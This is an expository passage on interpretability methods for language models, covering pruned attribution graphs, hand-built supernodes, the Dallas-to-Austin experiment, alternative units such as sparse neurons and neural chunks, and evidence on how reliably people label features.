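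Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of edges. A pruning step keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges, which can still be hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The table compares different pruning thresholds for one prompt about an acronym.

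| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from other nodes in the graph, rather than from errors or removed nodes. Only the last graph has fewer than 32 units, the limit Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed for visual concepts, and it leaves out over 40% of that input.

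The choice of transcoder also affects the length of the explanation. In an ordinary transcoder, each feature contributes to one layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, this produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues preferred a version whose features can contribute to all later layers. This reduced the chain to features in the first layer and shortened the average path through the graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3. They acknowledge that the shorter path may be less faithful, because the model may actually repeat the step.

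### Supernodes

Pruning wasn't enough, so the researchers also grouped related nodes by hand into *supernodes*. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. The researchers treated them as one unit because only the initial D mattered for the acronym and all three affected the same later nodes.

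*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such diagrams to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the simplified graph, a Dallas supernode leads to one for Texas, which combines with "say a capital" to produce "say Austin". The researchers tested this by suppressing the Texas features in the real model and activating California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They had chosen the feature groups before the test, so they could not adjust them to fit the result.

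A supernode combines several features under one label, much as "family has been involved with the courts" combined several factors for the child-welfare screeners, and it also hides differences between its members. Ameisen and colleagues generally group only nodes whose effects on later nodes have the same sign, which reduces the risk of hiding opposing effects. The screeners' court category, by contrast, merged a strong protective factor with a strong risk factor. Supernodes still hide other details. For example, one for Michael Jordan and other celebrities includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name.

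Grouping features by hand is slow, and the researchers found no automatic method that could replace it. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes an attempt to automate it by grouping features according to how they respond to prompts with different concepts. On graphs for two prompts about capital cities, the results had an average completeness of 0.83, and 0.53 on a stricter score that gives less partial credit. Two similar prompts are too few to show whether the method works more widely.

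Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even in these examples the graphs cover only a small part of what the model does.

### Other choices of unit

In 2025, OpenAI researchers went back to using neurons as the units of explanation. They trained small language models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so the researchers didn't need a second network to approximate them. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in a line of code, they could reduce the model to a small circuit of neurons and connections. But a model with so few connections is less capable than an ordinary model of the same size, so the method doesn't explain the large models already in use.

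In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) use a larger unit, a recurring pattern of activity across a group of neurons. They call it a chunk, by analogy with the way people group what they perceive, though nobody is yet familiar with the patterns in a network. One of their three methods starts from a known word. The invented example below shows the activity of three neurons at three occurrences of "cheese".

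| Neuron | First | Second | Third | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

With a tolerance of 0.2, neurons 1 and 3 belong to the pattern because they always stay close to their means, while neuron 2 varies too much. The method then checks whether new activity on those two neurons is about as close to (1.0, −0.5) as the examples were. If so, the activity counts as "cheese", regardless of neuron 2's value. A second method works without known words, and a third, for small networks, groups states that often follow one another.

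Wu and colleagues tested the third method on a small network that had learned to predict sequences containing the letters ABCD. They could read the current letter from the network's state without error. When they replaced that state with the one for another letter, the prediction changed accordingly. They also report that inserting such patterns into large language models changes which concepts appear in the models' output.

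*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) leaves the size of a unit open. It represents a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, in which a unit is any component that someone can describe. The descriptions must combine, following the wiring, into a correct account of the whole model. Each must also be detailed enough to reconstruct what its component does, within a chosen tolerance. This rules out true but useless descriptions, such as labelling every box "a mathematical function".

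Gauderis and colleagues then look for the shortest explanation that meets these conditions, and can redraw the diagram as long as the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, if a model identifies both an animal and its colour, and the original diagram mixes the two calculations, a better diagram would have one part for each and a simpler description. This makes structure part of the definition of a good unit, whereas an SAE only finds directions. They acknowledge that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals and abilities, but they measure it from the model's structure to avoid involving people.

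### Evidence from people

None of the tests of learned features described so far measured how well people outside the research teams can use them. In Leask and colleagues' matching test, a language model wrote the descriptions and chose the answers. Ameisen and colleagues used language models to score individual features, and left readers to judge whether the supernodes made sense. The researchers based the figure of a quarter of prompts on their own impressions. Other groups can now try the method using free software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, which hosts the interactive graphs, reports that researchers from five organisations have worked on replications and extensions. This access makes it easier to study how people read the graphs, but does not itself measure how well they do so.

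The most direct evidence that people can misname features when they have only text examples to go by comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who made this mistake while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. There are only 10,000 such problems, so they could plot exactly when each feature was active. The plots showed that they had given many of the features the wrong name. For example, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it was active only when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

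Both names fit 36 + 59, but for 27 + 48, someone who trusted the wrong name would expect the feature to be active when it isn't. The labelers were experts in the method, working on simple arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be much less reliable where nobody can plot every case, as with the many slightly different features involved in refusing a request. They still found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones.

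The Dallas experiments could provide material for a proper simulation test. Participants would see the graph and predict what the model writes after someone suppresses a supernode. The answers are already known. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing "say a capital" made it write something that wasn't a capital. The test would again need a comparison group without the graph, since anyone who knows American geography could guess that replacing Texas with California leads to Sacramento. Other groups could see 27, 55 or 236 nodes of the same graph, to find out when additional nodes stop helping.
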